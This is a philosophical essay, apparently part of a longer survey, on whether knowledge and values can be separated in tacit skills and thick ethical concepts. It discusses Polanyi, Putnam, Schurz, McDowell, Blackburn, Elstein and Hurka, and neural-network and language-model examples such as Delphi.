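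The same discussion offers a social explanation for the division between beliefs and values. If people start from similar assumptions about the world and differ mainly in what they want, they can pass on conclusions without explaining all their evidence. A traveller who trusts a stranger's report that the bridge is out can use it whatever the stranger's reason for crossing. This would give people a reason to keep their wants out of what they tell one another, but much less reason to keep them out of skills and likings they never have to report. If the explanation is right, the division should be sharper and more reliable in what people say than in what they leave unsaid.

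## Unstated valuing in acts of knowing, and skill in acts of valuing

Attempts to infer an agent's beliefs and values from behaviour assume that the two are separate. Some philosophers doubt this for tacit knowledge and tacit values. They argue that knowing already involves valuing and that valuing already involves knowledge and skill, so an observer would not find two distinct things to infer.

Causal dependence is weaker than inseparability. A woman's love of birds may cause her to learn their songs, but she could lose the love and still know the songs. Her love and her knowledge would be inseparable only if neither could exist or change without the other.

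### Attending from particulars to a whole

Polanyi thought that a person knows something by attending *from* its particulars *to* the whole they make up. Someone who recognizes a friend relies on the shape of his nose and the set of his eyes, but she attends to his face. The particulars get their meaning from what they contribute to the whole. Camouflage interferes with this, so that the viewer sees patches of colour but not the shape of the object they belong to.

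The philosopher Richard Allen, in *Polanyi's Overcoming of the Dichotomy of Fact and Value* (1996), explains how this picture of knowing is supposed to undermine the division between fact and value. People put particulars together well or badly, and they have to judge how well they are doing it as they go. Scientists could not begin their research without some sense of what is worth looking into. Polanyi wrote that they value precision, generality and intrinsic interest in a result. They also have to tell established facts from doubtful ones and promising lines of enquiry from dead ends. They learn these standards in training and mostly apply them without stating them. Polanyi also credited investigators with a "tacit foreknowledge of yet undiscovered things", which guides them towards a good problem.

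Allen calls this the first breach in the division between fact and value, but the breach is in the activity of science rather than in its results. Allen accepts that physics and chemistry leave value out of what they describe. A chemist may choose to study a reaction because it is interesting, but her equation for the reaction has no term for interest. Even the sense that a line of research is promising includes a factual expectation that it will lead to a discovery. A rival who hoped to prevent the discovery would want to know this just as much as the chemist does.

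It is also unclear whether Polanyi thought these appraisals could ever be put into words. Yu, in *Tacit Knowledge*, reports Harald Grimen's view that Polanyi was mainly concerned with what people cannot say while they are doing something. A pianist who tries to describe her fingering while playing will stumble, but she can describe it afterwards, or her teacher can. Abida Malik instead takes Polanyi to hold that some knowing can never be put into words. If Grimen is right, a scientist could later list her appraisals separately from her findings. If Malik is right, perhaps she could not, but the appraisals and findings may still be distinct even if nobody can state them separately.

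### Describing things that can go wrong

Allen argues that descriptions of machines and living things also breach the fact–value distinction. Someone who buys a calculator that adds wrongly will feel cheated, because anyone who calls a thing a calculator tacitly says that it works. Similarly, anyone who describes it as working out the square root of 198,760 implies that it will get the right answer, about 445.8. A list of the currents in its circuits would not include this standard. A heart can also fail, by not pumping enough blood, whereas a solar system cannot go wrong.

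Animals can also be mistaken by their own standards. Polanyi contrasted a trout that leaps at an angler's fly with a rat that drinks a saccharin solution. The trout is looking for the right kind of thing but is fooled by a good imitation, while the rat is satisfying a taste for sweetness that here brings it no nourishment. To describe either error, an observer has to work out what the animal was after.

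Allen concludes that at these levels "description is evaluation". This is true if evaluating means measuring something against a standard. But a historian can report that a guillotine worked perfectly and still wish it had jammed, because the standard comes from the machine's purpose, which the historian need not care about. Similarly, someone putting in a contact lens does not share the "aim" of her eyeblink reflex. The trout does have an interest in flies, but an observer who says so is stating a fact about the trout and need not want it to be fed.

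For the trout, seeing a fly and going for it may be one undivided state, like the one that brings chicks to a hen's call. Allen's argument does not show whether it is, because it concerns describing a trout rather than being one.

### Coherence, simplicity and beauty

Putnam (2004) argues in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that scientists rely on values when they choose between hypotheses. They prefer hypotheses that are coherent, simple or, as the physicist Paul Dirac put it, beautiful. Putnam calls these "epistemic values", meaning standards for what to believe. Scientists need them because observations alone do not determine which theory to accept. A scientist who draws a straight line through ten points on a graph is relying on a judgement of simplicity, since infinitely many other curves also pass through those points. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent years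 trying to replace such judgements with an algorithm, without success.

Putnam follows Roderick Firth in arguing that we cannot independently check whether epistemic values such as simplicity lead us to truth. This counts against the view that simplicity is only a useful sign of truth, like a red sky at night as a sign of good weather. People can check the weather the next morning without looking at the previous night's sky. To find out whether simple theories have usually been true, however, a historian has to decide which past theories were true and which records to trust, and she will use coherence and simplicity to decide. Putnam admits that justifying epistemic values this way is circular but thinks it is good enough for most of us. He also accepts that epistemic values differ from ethical ones, since they serve the aim of "right description of the world".

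If Putnam is right, nobody can justify a theory without relying on values. It is a further question whether the theory itself is evaluative. Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, shows how one could reach that conclusion from a view of truth that Putnam held in the 1980s:

1. A statement is true if and only if people ought to accept it, and ought not to accept its negation, under ideal conditions for judging it.
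2. Any statement is equivalent to the statement that it is true.
3. So "snow is white" is equivalent to a claim about what people ought to accept.

The same reasoning would make every statement evaluative. Bergström would block it by rejecting the second step for any theory that treats calling a statement true as evaluating it. Putnam had given up the first step by 1994. Without that step, whether snow is white is a separate question from what people ought to believe about snow, even if they always need epistemic values to find out its colour.

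### Values that guide an inquiry without entering its result

The standard reply to arguments like Putnam's is that the values guiding an inquiry can be separated from its findings. In *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), Gerhard Schurz defends a careful version of this reply, arguing that the justification of scientific knowledge should not depend on any fundamental values except epistemic ones. Interests such as wealth and prestige may influence which questions scientists ask and how people use the answers, but not what counts as evidence for an answer. Schurz therefore agrees with Putnam that science relies on some values, but disagrees with those who would allow non-epistemic values a role in justification.

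The philosopher Heather Douglas has argued that the rest get in anyway. Interests affect which question scientists ask, and the question affects which methods they use. Schurz answers with an idea from the theory of causation called "screening off". A drug company may ask which antidepressants work best because it wants to sell antidepressants. But once the question is precise, the best method of answering it is the same whoever asked and why:

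*P*(method | question, interest) = *P*(method | question)

If we already know the question, learning the company's motives doesn't further help us judge which method is best. The results may even go against those motives, for instance by showing that the drugs do little.

Another objection is that accepting a hypothesis always carries some risk of error, and how much risk is tolerable depends on what is at stake. Schurz considers people deciding whether to leave their homes because of a possible earthquake. Let *p* be the probability of a severe earthquake, *C*ₕ the cost of being at home when it strikes, and *C*ₗ the cost of leaving. Staying is better only if

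*p* < *C*ₗ / *C*ₕ

If *p* is 5%, people should leave if they think being caught in the earthquake would be more than 20 times as bad as moving out. Seismologists can report *p* and explain the rule without making that comparison for them. A mother with small children and a farmer with animals to feed can then each judge how bad the two outcomes would be.

Schurz's way of separating facts from values in a report is convincing. It does not refute Putnam's claim that epistemic values are values, because Schurz exempts them, but it fits the point that a finding can be stated without mentioning the values behind it. It also works only if someone can say what *p* is.

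### Perception that produces no stated finding

Douglas's own example involves the skill of classifying lesions in laboratory rats when looking for signs of cancer. Some lesions are hard to classify, and Douglas thinks how bad each kind of mistake would be affects where a researcher draws the line. Schurz replies that the researcher should mark the borderline cases and leave them out of the statistics. But recognizing borderline cases also takes skill, and how many the researcher sets aside may depend on which mistake worries her more.

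Schurz concedes that some risks of error may rest on implicit knowledge that scientists cannot inspect. They should then make the risks explicit as far as they can, and say so when they cannot. This is a sensible rule for what scientists publish, but it does not settle whether the researcher's way of seeing lesions has a factual part separate from her fears.

Psychologists have a method for testing this, called signal detection theory. It distinguishes how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart from how readily she gives one of the answers. Suppose a researcher calls 90% of cancerous lesions cancerous, but also says this of 30% of harmless ones. Her employer then starts penalizing false alarms, and the figures fall to 70% and 10%. In the simplest model, the two kinds of lesion produce overlapping, bell-shaped ranges of impressions of equal width, and her sensitivity is

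*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. Before the penalties, *d*′ is 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.8. Afterwards, it is 0.52 + 1.28, which is also 1.8. She can tell the lesions apart exactly as well as before, and has only become less willing to say "cancerous". Neither her standard nor the cue she responds to has to be put into words for this test to work.

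The method separates her ability from her threshold, but it does not show whether the threshold reflects her values. She might call many lesions cancerous because she dreads missing a cancer, or because she believes that most of these rats have cancer. Either would produce the same answers, much as Ann's and Beth's different beliefs and values led to the same preferences about the weather. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to change the consequences of mistakes while keeping the researcher's beliefs about the rats fixed.

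The same approach works for the cook and her butter sauce. She may have learned to notice the first signs of splitting only because she cared about smooth sauce. If she can spot that moment just as precisely when a guest pays her to split the sauce, her skill alone explains what she sees, and we do not need to mention the motive that led her to acquire it.

### Goals that decide what counts as the same situation

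Values might also affect perception earlier, by determining which differences an agent registers. Designers of artificial learners usually specify the possible situations, or "states", first and then attach rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, object that this approach treats description as prior to and independent of evaluation. They propose that both come from the agent's goal. They take the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. To someone who wants a drink of water, various objects are all "cups" because any of them would do.

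In their main example, a woman can walk to the park by any of six routes. If she only wants to get there, the routes are equivalent and she can treat them as one. If she also wants coffee, they fall into two groups, because only some pass her favourite café.

The mathematics generalizes this example. An experience *h* is a sequence of observations and actions, and each way of behaving makes some experiences more likely than others. A goal *g* ranks the resulting probability distributions from better to worse. Distributions that tie in the ranking belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek for "end" or "purpose". The agent's whole set of states is

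*S*_g = Δ(*H*) / ∼_g

which means all the probability distributions over experiences, sorted into classes that are equally good for goal *g*.

This is more than causal dependence, because the goal defines the classes. There is no telic state of "going past the café" until somebody cares about going past it. But the theory still needs facts that do not depend on the goal. The probability of an experience is a product of two things at each step, how likely the agent is to act in a certain way and how likely the environment is to respond in a certain way:

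*P*(*h*) = product over all steps of (environment's response × agent's action)

Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and set aside how it acquires one. The walker's model includes the café's location. If she gives up coffee, her two groups of routes merge into one, but she does not forget where the café is. If the café moves, she has to regroup her routes even though her tastes haven't changed. Her knowledge and her desires can therefore vary separately, even though neither alone determines the grouping.

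The theory's predictions about the brain support the same conclusion. Amir and colleagues expect the brain to represent two different hand movements towards the same button differently at the level of sensation and movement, and alike only at a more conceptual level. An agent could then keep track of differences that don't matter to its present goal. They also review findings that cells in the hippocampus that respond to particular places respond especially to places where an animal has a goal, and that some regions at the front of the brain carry both map-like information and information about value. These findings are good evidence that goals influence how the brain represents the world. They are weaker evidence that the two kinds of information are inseparable, since one brain region could carry both separately.

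### Knowledge and values that evolved together

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues from evolution that minds do not separate knowledge from values. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids being poisoned. Donald Campbell, who founded the evolutionary study of knowledge, called mechanisms like this aversion to bitterness "vicarious selectors" because they reject a dangerous action before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Heylighen holds that knowledge and values evolved together because both help organisms survive. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores a neutral background, and an unpleasant taste is an implicit prediction that the food will cause illness. Heylighen concludes that prediction and valuation are "inseparable" in practice.

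Another argument rests on the limits of computation. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways. No player could describe them all neutrally before deciding which she liked. She needs some sense of what is relevant before she starts, and Heylighen thinks values provide it.

The evolutionary argument supports a long history of mutual influence, but things that evolved together can still be separate, as flowers and bees are. Heylighen sorts the selectors by their main function. Pain and taste judge outcomes directly, while echolocation and learned links between causes and effects mainly support prediction. The chess argument shows that a limited mind needs some aim to direct its attention, but not that what it learns can serve only that aim. A player who is trying to lose cannot examine 10⁸⁸ games either. She will look at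 different moves than a player trying to win, but she uses the same knowledge of how a knight moves.

The bitter berry is a better case for inseparability. If an animal can use the taste only to spit out what is in its mouth, then its warning and its disgust are one state, for the same reason as with Evans's rat. They are one state because the animal can do so little with the taste. Their shared evolutionary history doesn't explain this, since it would be the same in an animal that could also use the taste to poison a rival.

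Heylighen applies the argument to large language models, which learn by predicting human-written text. They learn facts and moral attitudes in the same process, so a model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. But learning two things together does not make them inseparable. The same model can use its knowledge of poisons both to warn a parent about them and to write a poisoner's confession for a detective story.

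### Blueberries and friends

*Ah Motiva 2*, by Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), argues the converse, that valuing is made up of knowledge and skill. On this view, a human value consists of aspects of many parts of the mind, which also do other things, rather than being located in one part that the others refer to.

Friendship is one example. A woman notices her friend in a crowded street more easily than she would notice an acquaintance. If they have been drifting apart, seeing him may remind her that she cares about him. Her skills can also remind her. If she is used to playing duets with him, sitting down at the piano may make her miss him. Each of these habits helps keep the others going. Benson-Tilsen asks what would be left of the friendship if the woman lost everything she knew about her friend. She might still feel a rush of warmth on seeing him, but it could soon fade, because nothing would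 draw her back into the ways they used to spend time together.

The other example is picking blueberries. Someone who likes them has circuits that move her hands to the berries, vision that has become good at finding them, and perhaps a memory of where the nearest bushes are. With much smaller hands, she would have different circuits. Benson-Tilsen considers the natural objection that all this merely carries out a liking located deeper in the brain, and replies that to like blueberries, she has to know what they are, which she learns by dealing with them. Hands are not essential, but something has to do what they do, because otherwise nothing would make her liking a liking for blueberries in particular.

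This reply shows that something must connect the liking to blueberries, but not that whatever connects them is part of the liking. Liking blueberries also requires oxygen, which is not part of the liking, and a woman who loses the use of her hands does not like blueberries any less. Critics of the idea that a notebook can be part of someone's mind have likewise objected that a mind can depend on a thing without containing it.

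If knowing what blueberries are is part of liking them, it is equally part of hating them. In Anscombe's example, the shopper's list and the detective's list both include "butter", but one is still a list of things to buy and the other a record of what someone bought. A fruit picker who can't stand blueberries may have quicker hands and a sharper eye for them than anyone who enjoys them. Perhaps the best candidate for a perceptual part of liking blueberries is that they catch a person's eye when she is looking for something else, but they may also catch the eye of someone who is allergic to them.

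Friendship is a stronger example, because it seems to include knowing a particular person. In the studies of amnesia, patients with Korsakoff's syndrome tended to prefer the man with the good life story after they had forgotten virtually all of it, and Boswell chose the person who had been kind to him without knowing who it was. So a preference for someone can survive without most of the knowledge that Benson-Tilsen describes. But friendship involves much more than choosing whom to ask for help, and Boswell could not have remembered a joke he and that person had shared or wondered how the person was getting on.

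The knowledge and skills can also exist without the caring. A confidence trickster may spot his victim across a crowded street, remember her birthday and know how to cheer her up. He may have practised this so long that he does it without thinking. He is still not her friend, because he would use the same abilities to ruin her. So if a friendship has many parts, some of them are knowledge that could serve other purposes, and the trickster lacks the concern that would lead him to use it for her good.

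Benson-Tilsen claims only that human values are *presently* spread out, and answers "Maybe!" to the question of whether a better-organized mind would keep its values apart from its abilities. Even some human values may not be spread out. A commitment to parliamentary government can apply to taxes, wars and inventions that nobody has thought of yet, but it is not made out of someone's knowledge of these things. Benson-Tilsen compares it to a table that supports many objects and remains separate from them. The limited claim still matters to anyone who wants to change a person's values. A woman who decides to stop caring about a former friend may have to change the route she walks to work, the music she plays and what she notices in a crowd.

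## Evaluative concepts and moral know-how that resist rules

A dinner guest has heard that the host's business just failed. When someone asks the host how work is going, she interrupts with a question about the soup. Most people would call this tactful. The word implies that she spared someone embarrassment, so it describes what she did as well as praising her. "Cruel" similarly both describes and condemns. Philosophers call such concepts "thick" and contrast them with "thin" concepts such as good and wrong, which evaluate an act but barely describe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, philosophers have used thick concepts since the mid-twentieth century to argue about whether there is a robust fact–value distinction.

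Applying a thick concept, such as "tactful" or "cruel", is a largely tacit skill. A tactful guest who knows that a question would hurt probably could not define "tactful" or explain how she knew. A child hears adults call a few acts cruel, then uses the word for an act that nobody has discussed with him. If describing and evaluating cannot be separated in this skill, the fact–value distinction does not divide it. John McDowell is the best-known defender of the view that they cannot be separated.

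### Seeing what a situation calls for

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, and compares it to perception. A kind person need not have the concept of kindness. She may think of what she does only as "the thing to do", even if a more articulate observer would call some of her acts kind and others fair. Being soft-hearted is not enough, because she must also notice when the important fact about a situation is that someone has a right to something, even though respecting that right will upset someone else.

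Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome company. She goes to her friend instead. One could explain this by a belief, that her friend is in trouble, and a desire, her concern for her friends. McDowell accepts this explanation for the sake of argument but thinks it is incomplete. She also knew about the party, and she has other concerns that might have moved her. What made the difference was that her friend's trouble stood out, so that the party no longer seemed to be any reason to go out. McDowell argues that this "perception of salience" does not divide into awareness and desire:

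1. If it did, the desire would have to explain why her friend's trouble stood out from everything else she knew.
2. Concern for her friends does not explain this, because she could have that concern and still act on another. The explanation has to be her whole conception of how to live.
3. Nobody can write that conception down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules, a case would eventually turn up in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong.
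4. One can therefore understand her conception only through the way she sees particular situations, so it cannot be a separate ingredient of that seeing.

McDowell calls the third claim "uncodifiability" and defends it with Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, the source of Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus". He argues that people go on adding in the same way because they share a sense of which cases are similar. Since even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement is no less rational for depending on it openly. McDowell adds that it would be astonishing if a pupil guessed from a few examples a formula that his teachers could not state. He finds it more plausible that the examples changed which situations the pupil sees as alike.

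The last step of the argument is doubtful. A man looking for a house may be unable to list what he wants, so his wife can learn it only by watching his face as they go from room to room. His desire is still distinct from his awareness of how many bedrooms each house has. Similarly, a confidence trickster could know, as the woman does, that her friend is in trouble and would welcome company. McDowell could reply that the trickster doesn't see this as a reason to comfort the friend. That is true, but it suggests that seeing the trouble as salient already includes caring about it, and that the plain knowledge is separate from the caring.

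### Whether an outsider could learn to spot cruelty

McDowell's paper *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) deals with concepts for which there may be no such plain knowledge to fall back on. Its target is non-cognitivism, the view that value judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs about how things are. A non-cognitivist might hold that someone who has mastered "cruel" detects a certain feature of acts and disapproves of it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs McDowell's argument against this. Adapted to "cruel", it goes roughly as follows:

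1. People who have mastered "cruel" can apply it correctly or incorrectly to new cases, so they are not just venting their feelings.
2. If their skill divides into a factual part and an attitude, correct uses of the word must all respond to the same value-free feature.
3. The factual part would be the ability to detect this feature. An outsider could acquire it alone, and could then predict which new acts the community would call cruel without even trying to understand why they mind such acts.
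4. But there may be no pattern in these acts that is visible without that understanding, in which case the outsider could not make the predictions.
5. So the skill may not divide.

A father who reads his daughter's diary aloud at dinner, a farmer who leaves a dog tied up in the sun, and a teacher who praises one sister to wound the other are all cruel. Yet only the dog suffers physically, the teacher's words might have been kind on another occasion, and the next cruel act could be a silence. Simon Blackburn gave the name "shapelessness" to the idea that such cases have nothing in common in non-evaluative terms. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) takes the shape of a concept to be the real similarity between all and only the things that fall under it.

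Shapelessness is compatible with the common assumption that values depend on other facts. On that assumption, if two acts were alike in every non-evaluative respect, including their motives and circumstances, one could not be cruel and the other not. It does not follow that all cruel acts are alike in some non-evaluative respect. This shows only that shapelessness is possible. Väyrynen observes in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell claims to be removing a prejudice against the idea rather than proving it.

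McDowell also allows that an outsider could learn the word without sharing the community's attitude. Bernard Williams, who introduced the terms "thick" and "thin", likewise thought that an insightful observer could anticipate how people use such a concept by imaginatively grasping its evaluative point. A sadist, for example, knows which remark would be cruel and chooses it for that reason. So even if McDowell's argument succeeds, it ties the skill to understanding what people care about, which is a kind of knowledge, and not to caring about it oneself. By the test that Evans applied to the man who knew about the poison, the sadist's mastery of "cruel" is separate from what he values.

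McDowell's argument therefore does less damage to the psychological form of the fact–value distinction than it might seem to. It does give us reason to doubt that we can describe the sadist's knowledge without mentioning anyone's values. Blomberg complains that McDowell's defenders have not explained how grasping the point of a concept without accepting it differs from having a purely descriptive version of the concept.

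### Whether cruel acts need anything in common

R. M. Hare denied that the outsider would fail. He imagined himself as a "hard-bitten person" who could recognize the qualities that people call kind but did not esteem them. If shown someone with slightly different qualities, he could easily predict that other people would call that person kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" already has a descriptive sense from which to extrapolate, which is what McDowell questions. Hare's hard-bitten person has also presumably lived among people who value kindness and knows what they see in it, so he is not McDowell's outsider.

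Blackburn accepts that some evaluative concepts are shapeless but rejects the premise that people can apply a concept correctly only if the cases share a value-free feature. "Funny" is one of his examples, since we have no reason to expect all funny things to have anything in common apart from being funny. On Blackburn's view, consistency requires only that "it worries us if we cannot draw distinctions when we react differently". Someone who is disgusted when one comedian mocks a stammer but laughs when another does it has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or change one of her reactions, but she doesn't need a formula that covers every joke.

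If Blackburn is right, the ability to apply a shapeless concept could still divide into noticing facts and reacting to them. But the factual part would be an assortment of abilities rather than a single skill. These abilities, such as noticing a stammer or a dog's thirst, would belong together only because the same attitude follows each of them.

Blackburn doubts, though, that the most important thick concepts are shapeless. People know roughly what courage requires, which is overcoming dangers that would daunt others, and words with a shape are easier to teach. Blackburn also questions whether thick words have a fixed evaluation built into them. "Frugal" is often praise, but not when it describes a host's hospitality. If the evaluation can change between occasions while people still recognize frugality, the description can evidently be separated from the evaluation. The argument is less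 convincing for "cruel", although reviewers sometimes praise a comedian's cruel impressions.

### Descriptions that leave room for evaluation

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept that nobody could work out which acts are courageous or cruel without making some evaluations. But they reject the premise that if a thick concept can be separated into factual and evaluative parts, the factual part alone must determine which cases the concept applies to. They describe two ways description and evaluation could determine this together.

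In the simpler analysis, description narrows the field and evaluation does the rest. To call a distribution just is to call it good because of *something* about how it shares things out, without specifying what. An egalitarian thinks that equality makes a distribution good, while someone who believes in desert thinks it should match people's merits. Both are using the same concept, and they disagree about which distributions fall under it. Someone who called a distribution just because generous people had brought it about would be misusing the word. The general form is:

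*x* is good, and *x* has some properties of kind *A* that make anything that has them good.

The concept specifies the kind *A*, but evaluation has to determine which properties of that kind count.

Elstein and Hurka think the analysis of virtues and vices must include a further evaluation within the description. Courage, for example, involves accepting harm for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because what they died to protect outweighed the harm they accepted. Someone who resists a robber demanding "A nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Distinguishing the two requires judging the worth of the goal, and that judgement is useful outside discussions of courage, since if Greek civilization was worth dying for, it was also worth supporting in peacetime.

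On this analysis, cruelty is roughly causing something bad out of a desire for it or indifference to it. This explains two cases that Putnam thought no such analysis could. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused agony but were not normally cruel, because they neither desired their patients' suffering nor were indifferent to it. Someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain, because losing the talent is itself bad.

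Being able to analyze a concept doesn't show how anyone applies it, as Ryle would insist. A woman who winces at the story of the gifted young person may not first estimate the loss and then consider the motive. But the analysis suggests an experiment. We could tell her that the debaucher believed he was helping, and see whether she withdraws "cruel" while still thinking the loss was bad. Or we could tell her that the talent was for picking pockets, and see whether she withdraws the word while still thinking he was malicious. If her verdict responds separately to each change, her skill has parts, even if using it feels like a single act of seeing.

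McDowell's outsider would do better under this analysis than McDowell supposed. He could learn to recognize malice and indifference, learn what the community thinks is bad for people, and combine the two. But he would need to know how its members judge what is bad for people, and those judgements may follow no rule that anyone can state. Elstein and Hurka accept this possibility. If judgements about what is good resist rules, then judgements about courage and cruelty will too, because the thick concepts contain the thin ones.

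### Patterns that nobody can state

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against shapelessness itself in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start with the way descriptive information changes our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she broke it to save a life, and think she acted rightly. Later still, we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgement.

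Their main argument concerns learning. People learn a moral term from a finite number of examples, but can then apply it to new cases. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, a learner would have no basis for applying the term to some new cases and not others. They conclude that there must be a descriptive pattern, though the learner need not be able to state it, just as speakers need not be able to state the grammar of their language.

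Suppose acts differed in only 20 yes-or-no respects, such as whether anyone was in pain and whether the agent knew it. There would be 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of act. If a coin toss decided whether each kind was cruel, a child who had learned the right answer for 1,000 kinds would do no better than chance on the rest. Real children do much better, so the cruel kinds cannot have been picked at random.

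Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to what they regard as a platitude, that a predicate applies to something because of how that thing is. They infer that the things a predicate applies to must have something in common in their nature. Tsu replies in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) that this argument gives no compelling reason to reject shapelessness. One difficulty is that each cruel act could be cruel because of its nature, even if the part of its nature responsible varies from act to act.

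The argument from learning is stronger, but the pattern it establishes may include the people judging as well as the things they judge. Funny things might have nothing in common except that they make people with our sort of mind laugh. A scientist with a perfect model of human amusement could predict which jokes would succeed without finding any of them funny, but not from the jokes alone. Cruelty may be similar. Children who already share their parents' dislikes and sympathies can learn "cruel" from a few examples because they tend to find the same things alike. This is close to McDowell's account of learning, and it fits what Jackson, Pettit and Smith prove about learning from finite examples. It fits less well with their claim that the acts themselves have a descriptive pattern.

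Predicting what people call cruel is also different from knowing what is cruel. A model that perfectly predicted how a slave-owning society used the word "cruel" would reproduce the society's failure to recognize its treatment of slaves as cruel. Someone who thinks the society was mistaken needs a standard of correct use other than the society's own usage, and no theory of how people learn words supplies one.

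Väyrynen instead disputes the assumption that shapelessness has special consequences for values. Many non-evaluative concepts may be shapeless too. Perhaps only psychological terms can describe what all cases of believing something have in common. A man who believes it is going to rain might take an umbrella, cancel a picnic or leave his plants unwatered, and an animal with a very different brain might have the same belief. If concepts like belief are shapeless without mixing fact and value, the shapelessness of "cruel" does not show that it mixes them.

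### What neural networks learn

Blomberg reports a suggestion by Jonathan Dancy that artificial neural networks show how someone could master a shapeless concept. Paul Churchland had already used such networks as a model for moral knowledge, notably in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995). One of his favourite examples was a network that Garrison Cottrell and colleagues trained to recognize faces. It received a picture as a grid of brightness values and passed these through 80 intermediate units to a few output units, which indicated whether the picture showed a face, whether the face was male or female, and whose it was. A training procedure repeatedly made small changes to the strengths of the network's connections to reduce its errors, without anyone giving it a rule for recognizing faces.

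After training, each picture produced a pattern of activity across the 80 units, which can be treated as a point in an 80-dimensional space. Faces and other things occupied separate regions, and the face region was divided into male and female parts. Near the middle of each region was a typical case, or prototype. Churchland thought that people acquire moral knowledge in much the same way. A child learns to recognize lies, betrayals and cruelty from examples, and she learns far more than any rule she could recite. On this view, moral disagreements are often about which prototype a case resembles. In the dispute over abortion, for example, one side sees an early fetus as a tiny person and the other sees it as a growth. Persuading someone would then mean changing which resemblances stand out to her.

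A network like Cottrell's is good evidence that a skill can do without rules that anyone could state, but poor evidence for shapelessness. The network's only input was brightness values, so it could not have recognized new photographs unless those values contained a pattern. Its connection strengths amount to a formula for that pattern, although people could not make much use of it. A network can learn a shapeless concept if "shapeless" means only that no single feature is common to every case. But if it means that there is no descriptive pattern at all, the network's success is evidence that faces are not shapeless, and Churchland gives no reason to think that cruelty is different.

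The network also had no preferences about faces, and one that recognized cruelty equally well might have no aversion to it. So if moral knowledge is trained discrimination, it is not enough by itself to move a person, as in the case of the sadist.

Andy Clark, who shared Churchland's enthusiasm for neural networks, replied in *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving* (1996). He agreed that moral expertise goes beyond rules, but he thought Churchland treated moral talk as little more than a poor summary of that expertise. People with different training have to live together. Two parents who disagree about punishing their son cannot settle it if each only consults their own sense of fairness. If one says a punishment should not humiliate him, the other can see what she is attending to, suggest an alternative, and hold her to the principle next time. Training on more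 examples would not by itself give a network this ability.

Clark has also used an experiment by Sarah Boysen and colleagues to show that symbols can change what an individual does. A chimpanzee pointed at one of two dishes of treats and received the other dish. The chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger amount and losing it. But when the experimenters replaced the treats with numerals the chimpanzees had learned, they pointed at the smaller number. The numerals apparently enabled them to use their knowledge of quantity without their desire for the food interfering.

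In a further exchange in 2000, Churchland still held that moral skill is more basic than language, though talk could extend and regulate it. Clark answered that discussion and negotiation are part of what makes a practice moral. If Clark is right, a network that perfectly matched one person's moral reactions would still lack part of moral competence, because it could not explain those reactions to somebody who reacted differently.

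Later systems are more directly relevant to whether moral judgements follow a pattern. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save your child okay, and killing a bear to please your child wrong, though nobody had programmed in a rule about bears. Early users also found that adding a cheerful phrase could make it label atrocities acceptable, so it had not learned the whole pattern. Its successes are evidence that a learner with no stake in the matter can extend people's judgements to new cases. But Delphi learned from English sentences and people's moral verdicts, which both reflect what people care about, so it was not McDowell's outsider. A test of shapelessness would have to describe the cases in terms that do not already sort them by what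 matters to people.

### Whether thick concepts threaten the distinction

Even if thick concepts were as hard to divide as McDowell thinks, we would need a further argument to conclude that the fact–value distinction fails. Millgram (1995), in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, rejects the distinction on other grounds but argues that nobody has supplied this further argument.

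Millgram adapts a suggestion of Hare's and proposes that we put a star on a thick concept to mute its evaluation. "Cruel*" applies to whatever "cruel" applies to, but calling something "cruel*" does not condemn it. A critic may object that we can understand "cruel*" only because we already understand "cruel". Millgram answers that a concept can originate from another without continuing to depend on it. Programmers formed the word "debugging" from the word for an insect, but a novice can learn to debug a program without thinking about insects. Perhaps "cruel*" is different, and nobody could master it without understanding "cruel". Millgram admits that the technique looks "awfully fishy" but holds that critics of the distinction have to explain what is wrong with the technique.

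Even if only someone with a certain evaluative outlook could recognize cruelty, that would not show that facts and values are the same. Millgram compares this to the "fact-liver distinction". People without livers could not discern any facts, but facts are still different from livers. Perhaps an outlook only motivates people to learn a concept, as enthusiasm for stamps motivates a collector to learn the jargon. Or perhaps it helps determine which acts the concept covers. In that case the concept may combine a descriptive test with an evaluative one, as "delicious" might mean roughly that something is food of a certain sort and that the speaker likes it. We would then have no reason to expect the descriptive part to cover the same things as the whole concept. Elstein and Hurka later based their analyses on much the same idea.

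The comparison with livers works against the claim that we need values in order to discover facts. It is less effective against the view that cruelty is partly made up of what is bad for people, because perhaps we cannot describe cruelty without mentioning what is bad, whereas we can describe a mountain without mentioning livers. Elstein and Hurka's point that a concept can contain an evaluation and still have distinct parts is a better reply to this view.

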